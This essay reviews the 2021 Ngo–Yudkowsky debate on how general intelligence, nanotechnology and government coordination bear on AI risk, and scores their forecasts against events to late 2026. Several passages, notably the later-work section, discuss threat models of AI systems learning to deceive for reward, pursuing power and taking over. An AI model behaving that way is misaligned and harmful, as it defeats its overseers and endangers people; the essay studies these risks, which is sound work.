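Yudkowsky usually regarded the difference in intelligence between a "village idiot" and Einstein as very small. On 4 October, Ngo used this view to argue against him. Ngo expected AIs to become better at research than a village idiot before anyone built AGI, while Yudkowsky had said that narrow AIs would not surpass humans at research. If both claims were true, narrow AIs would have to stop improving somewhere between the village idiot and Einstein. Ngo argued that this would be an odd coincidence, since both are general intelligences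 with nearly the same brains.

Yudkowsky replied that he suspected the limit lay below the village idiot. He now thought the interval was somewhat wider than he used to, because DeepMind's Go programs took a couple of years to get from professional level to beating everyone. But he still thought AIs without much general intelligence would not reach even the lower end of the interval in science. Ngo called this a strong prediction.

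They then tried to find a test. Ngo replaced the village idiot with someone at the 10th percentile of human intelligence, which Yudkowsky said was far too high a standard for GPT-3. Ngo proposed giving such a person an economics textbook for a month and comparing their answers with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from a textbook, and said it would be fairer to have the person read a thousand arguments about inflation on Reddit and practise writing more of them. He readily granted that GPT-3 might be superhuman at rearranging sentences about economics, but considered this about as relevant to science as a calculator's arithmetic.

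Published papers would not settle the matter either. Yudkowsky thought that much of academia already produces scientific-sounding text that adds nothing, and that real science passes from mentor to student in rare lineages. Ngo pointed out that, on this view, a narrow AI might write well-reviewed papers without counting as a scientist, which made it harder to find a test whose result they would predict differently. Yudkowsky then came across a report that three MIT students had already fooled journals with computer-generated papers.

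Ngo also asked how much scientific progress would slow if everyone's IQ fell by 30 points. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised if such a civilisation never reached AGI, because humans are only barely capable of science. Ngo thought humans were barely capable of civilisation, rather than of science. He argued that people can improve a plough by tinkering but could not discover relativity that way, so it would be surprising if both required almost the same minimum intelligence. Yudkowsky accepted that his view implied a narrow gap between the intelligence needed to develop agriculture and that needed to develop computers.

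### Nanotechnology and two strawberries

Ngo wrote that Yudkowsky seemed not to expect superhuman AI mathematicians before AGI. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying he was "pretty fine" with the idea of something proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends. He was more doubtful about it designing nanomachinery that protein-built factories could make, which he considered a different order of problem. He also thought it was no coincidence that, of the two, only nanomachinery offered a route to a pivotal act.

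Yudkowsky had given another threshold on 14 September. An AI has to design a nanosystem or biosystem that makes two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level but not the molecular level, and puts them on a plate. He did not think anyone could get an AI to do this without the world ending. There might be a safe way, but he expected people to find the dangerous way first. The example illustrated a more general threshold, which was inventing a whole engineering discipline in an area where one can't run many detailed simulations with little computation. Ngo thought this threshold was reasonable. A reader later objected that an enormous amount of ordinary trial and error might be enough to make the strawberries. In that case, humans would remain useful throughout the project, and the AI would need less of a leap in intelligence than Yudkowsky assumed.

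On 4 October, Ngo asked Yudkowsky which mental steps nanotechnology would require. Yudkowsky listed discarding the assumptions behind one's earlier answers, finding new ways to represent a problem, and working out which questions to ask. He said an AI would have to do this in unfamiliar areas where nobody could supply a billion training examples. He asked why an AI that could do all that would not also notice itself and the existence of humans.

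Ngo suggested that engineers had built early car engines without relying much on deep principles. Yudkowsky answered that steam engines did not work until people had the mathematics of heat, which Ngo found interesting and did not dispute. But Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines, although James Watt's later improvements did draw on measurements of heat.

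Ngo then concluded that a system like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does only a small part of what nanotechnology requires, because it can't invent new concepts. Yudkowsky agreed, and said this was why DeepMind had not taken over the world the year before. Ngo found this "fairly persuasive", but expected people to find increasingly clever uses for narrow systems. For instance, if there were too few simulations, they might train another system to help produce them. Yudkowsky replied that a civilisation with too little data for its AI can't solve this by training another AI to generate the data, because it lacks the data for that too.

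Walking through the steps made Yudkowsky's position more compelling to Ngo, though he wondered how much of this came from a general feeling that intelligence is magic. He became more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence would arrive with a sharp jump. But he also thought that if nanotechnology required so much, AGI was probably further away, and people would have longer to do interesting things with narrow AI.

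### The forecasts and the record to December 2026

| Statement in 2021 | What has happened | Does it separate the two views? |
|---|---|---|
| Both: mathematics is easier for AI than nanotechnology | AI has proved major theorems but has not invented nanotechnology | No, they agreed |
| Yudkowsky: GPT-4 will not write correct science papers, and GPT-5 probably won't | True of GPT-4; GPT-5 was more than a larger GPT-3 | Hardly, since Ngo made no rival forecast |
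| Yudkowsky: "Stack More Layers" alone will probably not reach AGI | Developers also added large-scale reinforcement learning | No, Ngo was undecided about new methods |
| Ngo: networks can't easily use more computation while running | Models now reason for longer on harder problems | Slightly, in Yudkowsky's favor |
| Yudkowsky: AGI may kill everyone before self-driving cars are commercial | Driverless taxis carry paying passengers | Slightly, against Yudkowsky |
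| Yudkowsky: GDP will stay on trend until the world ends | World growth has stayed close to 3% a year | Not yet |
| Ngo: an AI trained on short tasks may lose track after a week | Agents work alone for hours, but developers train them on long tasks | No, his condition no longer holds |

Mathematics has produced the most striking results. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had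 checked it.

In 2021 both men expected AI to succeed at mathematics early. Ngo predicted that AIs could do it shallowly because "math is like go", though they would need new techniques. Yudkowsky also thought mathematics was shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go. Yet the proof of the Riemann hypothesis alarmed him. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he called the hypothesis the obvious "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of enriched uranium. In 2021 he had used proving the hypothesis as an example of what AI could do without being able to invent nanotechnology. The two comments are consistent, since a warning has to come before the disaster, but the earlier one suggests that the proof alone is weak evidence that AI is close to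 that threshold.

It will also remain unclear whether Claude's work was shallow in Yudkowsky's sense until mathematicians have worked through the ideas. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that the problem probably required a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, which sounds like the invention of concepts that Yudkowsky considered deep. But an enormous search through known methods might also produce 17 million lines. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that versions in ordinary mathematical writing ran to more than 250,000 pages and that one number theorist thought the argument drew on most of the field's last 50 years.

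The way current models are trained makes the question harder. Yudkowsky had attributed GPT-3's shallowness to how it learned, and reinforcement learning on difficult problems may produce deeper patterns. He could therefore say that AI became good at mathematics once developers stopped relying on shallow training. But in that case, AIs with some depth have already done a lot of useful work without destroying the world, which is closer to what Ngo hoped for. If the models' abilities are still shallow, Yudkowsky's suspicion that shallow systems would stop below the level of a village idiot looks wrong, at least for mathematics. He could still reply that mathematics is not science. Williams allows that the models' ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so they might struggle to plan a wedding.

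Yudkowsky had considered something close to this on 4 October 2021, when he asked himself whether people might, within five years, find any way to get science papers out of shallow systems. He could not rule it out, but he thought a system that managed it would probably have learned something deep in the process. In October 2026, just as the five years ran out, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once. Williams counts 706 significant ones, while Torres, summarising *Quanta Magazine*, gives 377, most of them from a single prompt. The results are mathematics rather than experimental science, so they only partly match what he asked about. The Riemann proof required months of repeated work under Alpöge's guidance, which fits Ngo's expectation that humans would fill the gaps in what AIs can do.

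Yudkowsky's predictions about computation held up better. Ngo said that networks couldn't easily use more of it while running. Yudkowsky replied that people would for that reason invent designs that could, plausibly before they reached general intelligence. He had said in September that the dangerous system would probably be one that people could run with more computation, like DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, which could search further ahead, and unlike GPT-3. Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, and these models often do better when they spend longer on a problem.

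On 14 September, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected AGI to kill everyone "before self-driving cars are commercialized". He reasoned that regulators would delay the cars while AGI advanced quickly. A driverless taxi service had been open to the public in part of Phoenix since 2020, so he presumably meant commercialization on a larger scale. On 14 November, before the log was published, he called the remark incautious and suggested replacing "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised if" or "would very tentatively guess that". The spread of driverless taxis counts a little against this reasoning, but he had also allowed for scenarios in which limited AI could drive long before AGI arrived.

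Yudkowsky gave a similar reason for expecting GDP to stay on trend. The world already knew how to build cheap houses and design vaccines quickly, he said, but regulation prevented it, and smarter AI would not change that. He expected companies to make easy profits in unregulated businesses instead, such as online anime companions that hold humanlike conversations, which are now a real product. Ngo agreed that regulation was a huge problem but doubted it was severe enough to cause a sudden transition. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought Yudkowsky's point was fair and moved somewhat towards expecting less AI to be in use before it became dangerous.

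World output grew by a little over 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, slightly less than before the pandemic. That fits Yudkowsky's forecast so far, but Ngo had not said when the great wealth would arrive. In his follow-up comments of 14 November, Yudkowsky said he would be "very pleasantly surprised" if people spent five years with AIs that could raise world GDP dramatically and were actually using them for that. Such a period would count against him more clearly.

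## Ngo's doubts about the theory, and what Ngo concluded then and later

Ngo also had a more general reason to doubt Yudkowsky's forecasts: Yudkowsky had trusted an elegant theory too much once before. They began their 14 September discussion by comparing the two cases, then argued about what expected utility theory predicts and what governments would do about AGI.

### Recursive self-improvement

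In 2008, Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how quickly AI would advance. Yudkowsky's best argument for a sudden jump was recursive self-improvement. With deep learning, AI later advanced quickly because developers used far more computing power, without any AI redesigning itself. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had concentrated on one powerful abstraction and paid too little attention to what else might happen first. He suspected Yudkowsky was now doing the same with consequentialism. Both agreed that a very consequentialist AI would be dangerous, but Ngo thought other factors might matter more in the years before anyone built one.

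Yudkowsky replied that his old argument was sound but concerned a different subject. He compared it to a company's ideas about serving a million users, which may be perfectly correct even if the company fails because it can't hire enough programmers to write the app. He had claimed that self-improvement would take an already capable AGI much further, not that it would bring AI to human level, and he still expected that further improvement if people lost control of a sufficiently smart AGI. He said he had made the mistake of concentrating on answering Hanson and so overlooked more boring ways Hanson could be wrong.

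Ngo pointed out that a forecast needs the further premise that nothing else will make the abstraction much less relevant. Yudkowsky accepted this, and said people should learn to state such premises aloud. For example, someone who is 90% sure of a theory, and 70% sure that nothing else will intervene if it is true, should be only 63% sure of a conclusion that needs both.

Yudkowsky thought it reasonable to expect another surprise before AGI, but not one that helps in a particular way. He compared expecting such a helpful surprise to hoping to win the lottery because the first ball is a 37. He had already advised people to prepare for a "miracle", meaning a favorable event that his model didn't predict. Ngo had taken the word to mean something with a negligible probability. When Ngo pressed him for a number, Yudkowsky put the chance of a miracle saving humanity at less than 10%, largely because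 people seemed too unprepared to take advantage of one.

Deep learning shows that a theory can be right about its subject and still be a poor guide to what happens first. But this surprise brought powerful AI sooner, so it is a reason for less confidence rather than for optimism. Ngo's hopes depended on AI staying for a while at interesting levels below superintelligence, and Yudkowsky acknowledged elsewhere that progress without self-improvement made such a period more plausible.

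### What expected utility theory predicts

Ngo then asked what a human's utility function assigns values to. Yudkowsky again recommended exercises, such as finding dozens of ways to drain money from inconsistent agents like the apple trader. Ngo gave two examples: turning down money out of a sense of honour, and the instinct not to kill. People often don't regard such things as means to an end. Yudkowsky replied that this shows only how little people notice about the structure of their own choices.

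Ngo thought this structure would carry over to a new environment only if people could reflect on it or the two environments were very similar. Yudkowsky answered, much as he had about handaxes, that simple patterns carry over widely, and he later offered the Apollo programme as evidence for utility theory. Apollo is good evidence that human abilities carry over, but weaker evidence that a single mind comes to resemble a utility maximiser, since the programme employed 400,000 people at its peak.

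Ngo wanted to know which successful predictions the theory had made. Deep theories usually turn out to apply in places nobody had thought of, and he was unsure whether this one was deep. Yudkowsky answered that most of its predictions are things people already know. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans enjoy sex. If evolution had not shaped human minds, people might just as well have wanted to roll down hills, so the prediction has content even though a critic may call it common sense. Utility theory similarly predicts that people want some things more than others, consider some outcomes likelier than others, and combine the two when they choose. It also predicts that people will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making money.

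Ngo replied that people easily overestimate how well a beautiful theory fits facts they already have, and that testing predictions made in advance is almost the only reliable protection. Yudkowsky said that there are only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and humans, and that people can either reason about those or profess humility while relying on an unstated theory. He added that somebody lost in a forest without a map still tries to work out which way is north. Ngo answered that he thought they were less lost than Yudkowsky believed, so it mattered whether the theory that implied they were lost had weaknesses.

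Yudkowsky later complained that Ngo applied this standard selectively. Ngo had asked for his biggest disagreement with an essay by Paul Christiano, who expected AI to advance more gradually than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo had demanded advance predictions from that essay too, since much of it explained why its theories need not fit the known pace of human evolution. The complaint is fair, although a weakness in Christiano's essay doesn't strengthen Yudkowsky's theory. In another session, Ngo asked what Yudkowsky had predicted between about 2008 and 2015. Yudkowsky had already said on 14 September that in 2014 he did not foresee AI mastering Go within two years, and that such forecasts are very hard to make.

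Bayes' rule helps to separate what is right on each side. It describes how evidence E should change the odds between two hypotheses:

new odds = old odds × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

The formula does not depend on whether people learned E before or after they thought of H₁, so Yudkowsky was right that old facts can support a theory. But to favor his hypothesis over Ngo's, the evidence must be more likely if his hypothesis is true than if Ngo's is. Ngo thought that AIs might do a great deal of useful research before they strongly pursued goals of their own. He did not deny that people have preferences, and both hypotheses make it almost certain that they do, so this fact hardly changes the odds between them.

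### A metaphor or a theory

The argument continued in public after the log appeared. Shah and Yudkowsky reproduce a comment in which Yudkowsky said that Ngo was confusing two kinds of idea. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, and it led astronomers to Neptune. Yudkowsky thought probability theory was more like calculus, a tool for organising what people observe. In his view, people shouldn't require calculus to produce impressive discoveries before they use it on the planets. They should ask how anyone knows that the planets move in the way a particular piece of calculus describes.

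Ngo replied that he first had to know whether the abstraction made sense. Calculus applies to planets in a clearly defined way. But if the financier George Soros told him that some event was a prediction of "reflexivity", Soros's theory of how beliefs and markets affect each other, Ngo could not tell whether the theory really implied it. He felt much the same about consequentialism. A full explanation would have been best, but Yudkowsky found that so difficult that Ngo had asked for advance predictions instead. Like bets, they help distinguish a well-defined idea from an evocative metaphor. Ngo said he stood by his public comments more than by his claims in the debate. The public comments do make a better case, because they apply even if old evidence counts in full.

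One reader met his request with a prediction about bacteria. Bacteria need energy and various chemicals, and can often convert one chemical into another and back. If a cell uses its resources efficiently, the reader argued, it should be possible to assign each resource a value v so that the cell suppresses any reaction that turns more valuable ingredients into less valuable products. Suppose that turning A into B uses up some energy E, and turning B back into A yields none. For both reactions to be worthwhile, the values would have to satisfy

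v(A) + v(E) ≤ v(B) and v(B) ≤ v(A), so v(E) ≤ 0.

Energy is valuable to a cell, so the cell should not run both reactions at once. The reader had seen no data on this, and allowed for exceptions where a cell burns energy for another purpose, such as responding quickly to changes. If biologists found wasteful reactions with no such purpose, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

Ngo called this a very useful example and thought that collecting more of them was among the most promising ways to bridge the gap. It shows that the theory can yield a testable prediction. But a bacterium could pass the test without planning anything, so a successful result would be little evidence of when an AI's research ability becomes dangerous.

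Soares had tried to state Ngo's objection more sharply on 18 September. Everyone agreed that a sufficiently capable AI would pursue its goals coherently, but Yudkowsky's forecast also required the theory to apply to the least capable system that could make a difference. Soares compared this to the conservation of momentum, which holds everywhere but still misleads people who forget that throwing a ball forward pushes the Earth back. He thought Yudkowsky was confident about two things he hadn't fully explained. One was that a qualitative gap separates the AIs that can end the period of danger from their predecessors. The other was that developers would cross this gap in a world that still looked much like the present one.

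Soares guessed that much of this confidence came from imagining concrete scenarios rather than from the theory. In those scenarios, every plan strong enough to save the world seemed to involve something close to a dangerous AI. If he was right, Ngo's demand for predictions addressed only part of the basis for the confidence, and Ngo would have done better to offer scenarios of his own. Soares wanted those too, but they would have depended on what governments did.

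### How hard governments would have to try

On 14 September, Yudkowsky said the single most likely outcome was that governments would prepare for AGI about as well as they had for the 2007 mortgage crisis. He put the chance of this above 50% for any particular government, such as the American or the British. If a government did react, he expected it to blunder in some unpredictable way, as the US Food and Drug Administration did when it banned hospitals from using their own Covid tests. He thought governments could cooperate at most as much as the United States and the Soviet Union had to avoid nuclear war, which included having a direct line between their leaders.

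Ngo suggested that the pandemic might also show that governments will restrict new technologies at colossal expense to avoid even a small risk of great harm. Yudkowsky found this absurdly optimistic, and pointed out that there was no effective global ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Ngo said he was only showing that Yudkowsky chose the most pessimistic interpretations, not making a forecast. When Ngo also mentioned the lockdowns, Yudkowsky admitted he hadn't realised they were an option.

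In his written case of 25 September, Ngo tried to make the disagreement more precise by proposing a measure of "competent power", which combines how seriously decision-makers take a problem with how much power and competence they bring to it. His estimates, which he called wild speculation, put the bans on chemical and biological weapons lowest, followed in roughly ascending order by the response to Covid, nuclear non-proliferation, the International Space Station, climate change, Project Apollo, and the First and Second World Wars. The space station had cost the United States about $75 billion and Apollo $156 billion in 2019 dollars.

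| Measure | Effort according to Ngo | Yudkowsky's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China stop any other country from becoming a leader in AI | Banning chemical and biological weapons | Closer to the First World War |
| The US and China enforce a ban on AIs above a certain level of autonomy | Fighting climate change | Harder than a joint project, because other countries must comply |
| The US and China start a joint AGI project in good faith | Project Apollo | Odd to rank this as the hardest, since only two countries have to agree |

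Yudkowsky argued that countries could ban chemical weapons because people found them awful and nobody made much money from them. AI was profitable, he said, so America's allies would not want to shut down their chip factories, especially if the United States and China could carry on. He compared a ban to forbidding other countries from using modern metal-forging so that none could get ahead in building aircraft. Carl Shulman agreed that AI would be much harder to ban than chemical weapons, which had little military value. He added that the Soviet Union had built the largest biological weapons programme in history after agreeing to a ban.

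Shulman disputed the comparison with metal-forging, because metal-forging exists all over the world, while the most advanced chips came from a single supply chain. That chain depended on ASML, a Dutch company whose best machines contain over 100,000 parts. If dangerous AI needed a lot of computing power, this would make a ban vastly easier. On 4 October, Yudkowsky said he had "updated somewhat" and that locking down AI chips might need only as much cooperation as the First World War, rather than the Second. He still worried that other countries would copy the supply chain, perhaps with slightly older technology, and that only military threats would stop them.

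Shulman replied that China had already spent tens of billions of dollars trying. He thought that if aliens seized ASML and its suppliers, the rest of the world would take between two and ten years to replace them, and Yudkowsky found this reasonable. So control of the supply chain could give the first builders more time, though it would do little about chips that people already owned.

### Ngo's update and the record since

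Ngo expected governments and society to put about as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into Covid. He thought it plausible but unlikely that they would put in as much as they had into climate change. He also thought that arguments for alignment would become stronger as researchers found compelling examples of AIs misbehaving, and that problems generally become easier to understand and solve as they come closer. But by his own scale, Covid-level effort would cover only the first measure in the table, and Yudkowsky thought he had badly underestimated the effort that measure would take.

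He therefore concluded that the measures required too much to justify his initial optimism about governance. Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism had convinced him less than he expected. Overall, he now thought the risk from AI was higher than he had before, though he gave no figure and expected his views to remain unsettled. The debate moved him towards Yudkowsky's conclusion mainly by changing his views on politics, a subject on which Yudkowsky claimed no special knowledge.

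Governments have since done more than Yudkowsky's default forecast, which was that two cabinet officials somewhere might hold a high-level discussion. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. But the declaration is not binding, and by late 2026 the two countries had neither a joint AGI project nor a common ban on highly autonomous AIs. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and the Netherlands and Japan have imposed their own controls. These measures rely on the bottleneck Shulman described, but their purpose is to hold back a rival, and American companies have continued to build larger systems.

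MIRI now calls for an international halt. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that countries should monitor large collections of AI chips and be ready to use force against those that evade the rules. In 2021 Yudkowsky had said that only an effort on the scale of the Second World War would begin to gain significant time, and that governments would not come close to it. He can call for a halt he considers unlikely without contradicting himself, but the proposal is closer to Ngo's political suggestions than to melting GPUs.

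### What Ngo said in 2022

The following March, Filan asked Ngo what the debate had changed. Ngo said that explaining his views on governance to Yudkowsky had shown him how much detail they lacked, so he had started working on a governance research agenda. He had also underestimated how much Yudkowsky's position relied on a few deep abstractions that fitted together. He and Rohin Shah had tried hard to find a precise argument from utility functions to AGI, and he thought they had failed because none existed. He now saw utility functions as pointing towards a later theory of intelligence that Yudkowsky partly understood but could not yet state.

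Ngo said that he and Yudkowsky agreed more than their debate suggested. He accepted two arguments about extremely intelligent systems. The first is that an obedient AI has to choose intermediate steps towards the goals people give it, and those people are part of the world it plans about. As the AI gets better at planning, it becomes increasingly unnatural for it to make an exception for humans and never treat them as means. The second is that an AI that learns to think abstractly may turn a small goal into a much larger one. Ngo doubted that these arguments applied equally to AIs somewhat better than humans at research, and compared MIRI's approach to designing a train by asking what happens to it near the speed of light.

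Ngo gave dogs as an example of how practice can differ from theory. In some abstract sense, breeders reward dogs for whatever would make them more successful, including taking over the world, but dogs have not developed motives of that kind. Ngo hoped that the same might be true of systems more intelligent than humans. The example illustrates imperfect selection well, but it is less reassuring about AIs that, unlike dogs, can understand what taking over would achieve.

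Ngo was just as critical of researchers who worked closer to machine learning. Some hoped to build "myopic" AIs that care only about the near future. He objected that a highly competent AI must have been under some pressure to achieve things over long periods, and nobody had explained why it would not then pursue long-term goals. The objection resembles what Yudkowsky had told him about planning. It also challenges Ngo's own hope for AIs trained on short tasks, which depends on their being able to do enough before they need that kind of competence.

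Ngo still hoped to hand much of the alignment work to AIs. Filan objected that good safety research requires both planning and an understanding of humans, which might be the dangerous combination. Ngo agreed that people could not simply tell an AI to solve alignment, and he could not name a specific proposal that he thought would work. He called "pivotal act" a bit of a misnomer, since he imagined the world gradually recognizing the problem and dealing with it. Roughly half of his concern was about alignment itself, and a quarter was about related governance failures. The rest was about misuse and about conflicts caused by rapid technological change.

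### Later work on the same questions

Ngo soon wrote a case for the danger that does not depend on utility theory. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), he, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann start from how developers train large models. They argue that an AI that understands its own situation could learn to behave deceptively when this earns more reward. It could also learn goals that extend well beyond its training tasks and seek power to achieve them. These conclusions resemble Yudkowsky's, but researchers can look for each step of the argument in existing models, the kind of test Ngo had asked for in 2021.

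Ngo took up the dispute about evidence in *Why I'm Not a Bayesian* (2024). Bayesians assign each proposition a probability of being true. Ngo argues that many useful claims are vague or only approximately true, so a single probability describes them badly, and that people should think more about how good their models are. For example, Newton's theory of gravity is strictly false but accurate enough to send a spacecraft to the Moon. This fits his position in 2021, when he asked how closely the first powerful AIs would resemble an ideal agent rather than whether expected utility theory was true.

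*Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency* (2025) is Ngo's search for a replacement. He compares expected utility maximisation with active inference, a theory from neuroscience on which agents act to make their own predictions come true. He proposes treating an agent as a coalition of smaller agents with different goals, so that similar principles could describe a mind, a company or a country. The proposal is a sketch for a research programme, not yet a finished theory, and it still needs to make the kind of predictions Ngo asked Yudkowsky for. It also wouldn't necessarily mean that powerful AIs are safe, because coalitions can seek power too.
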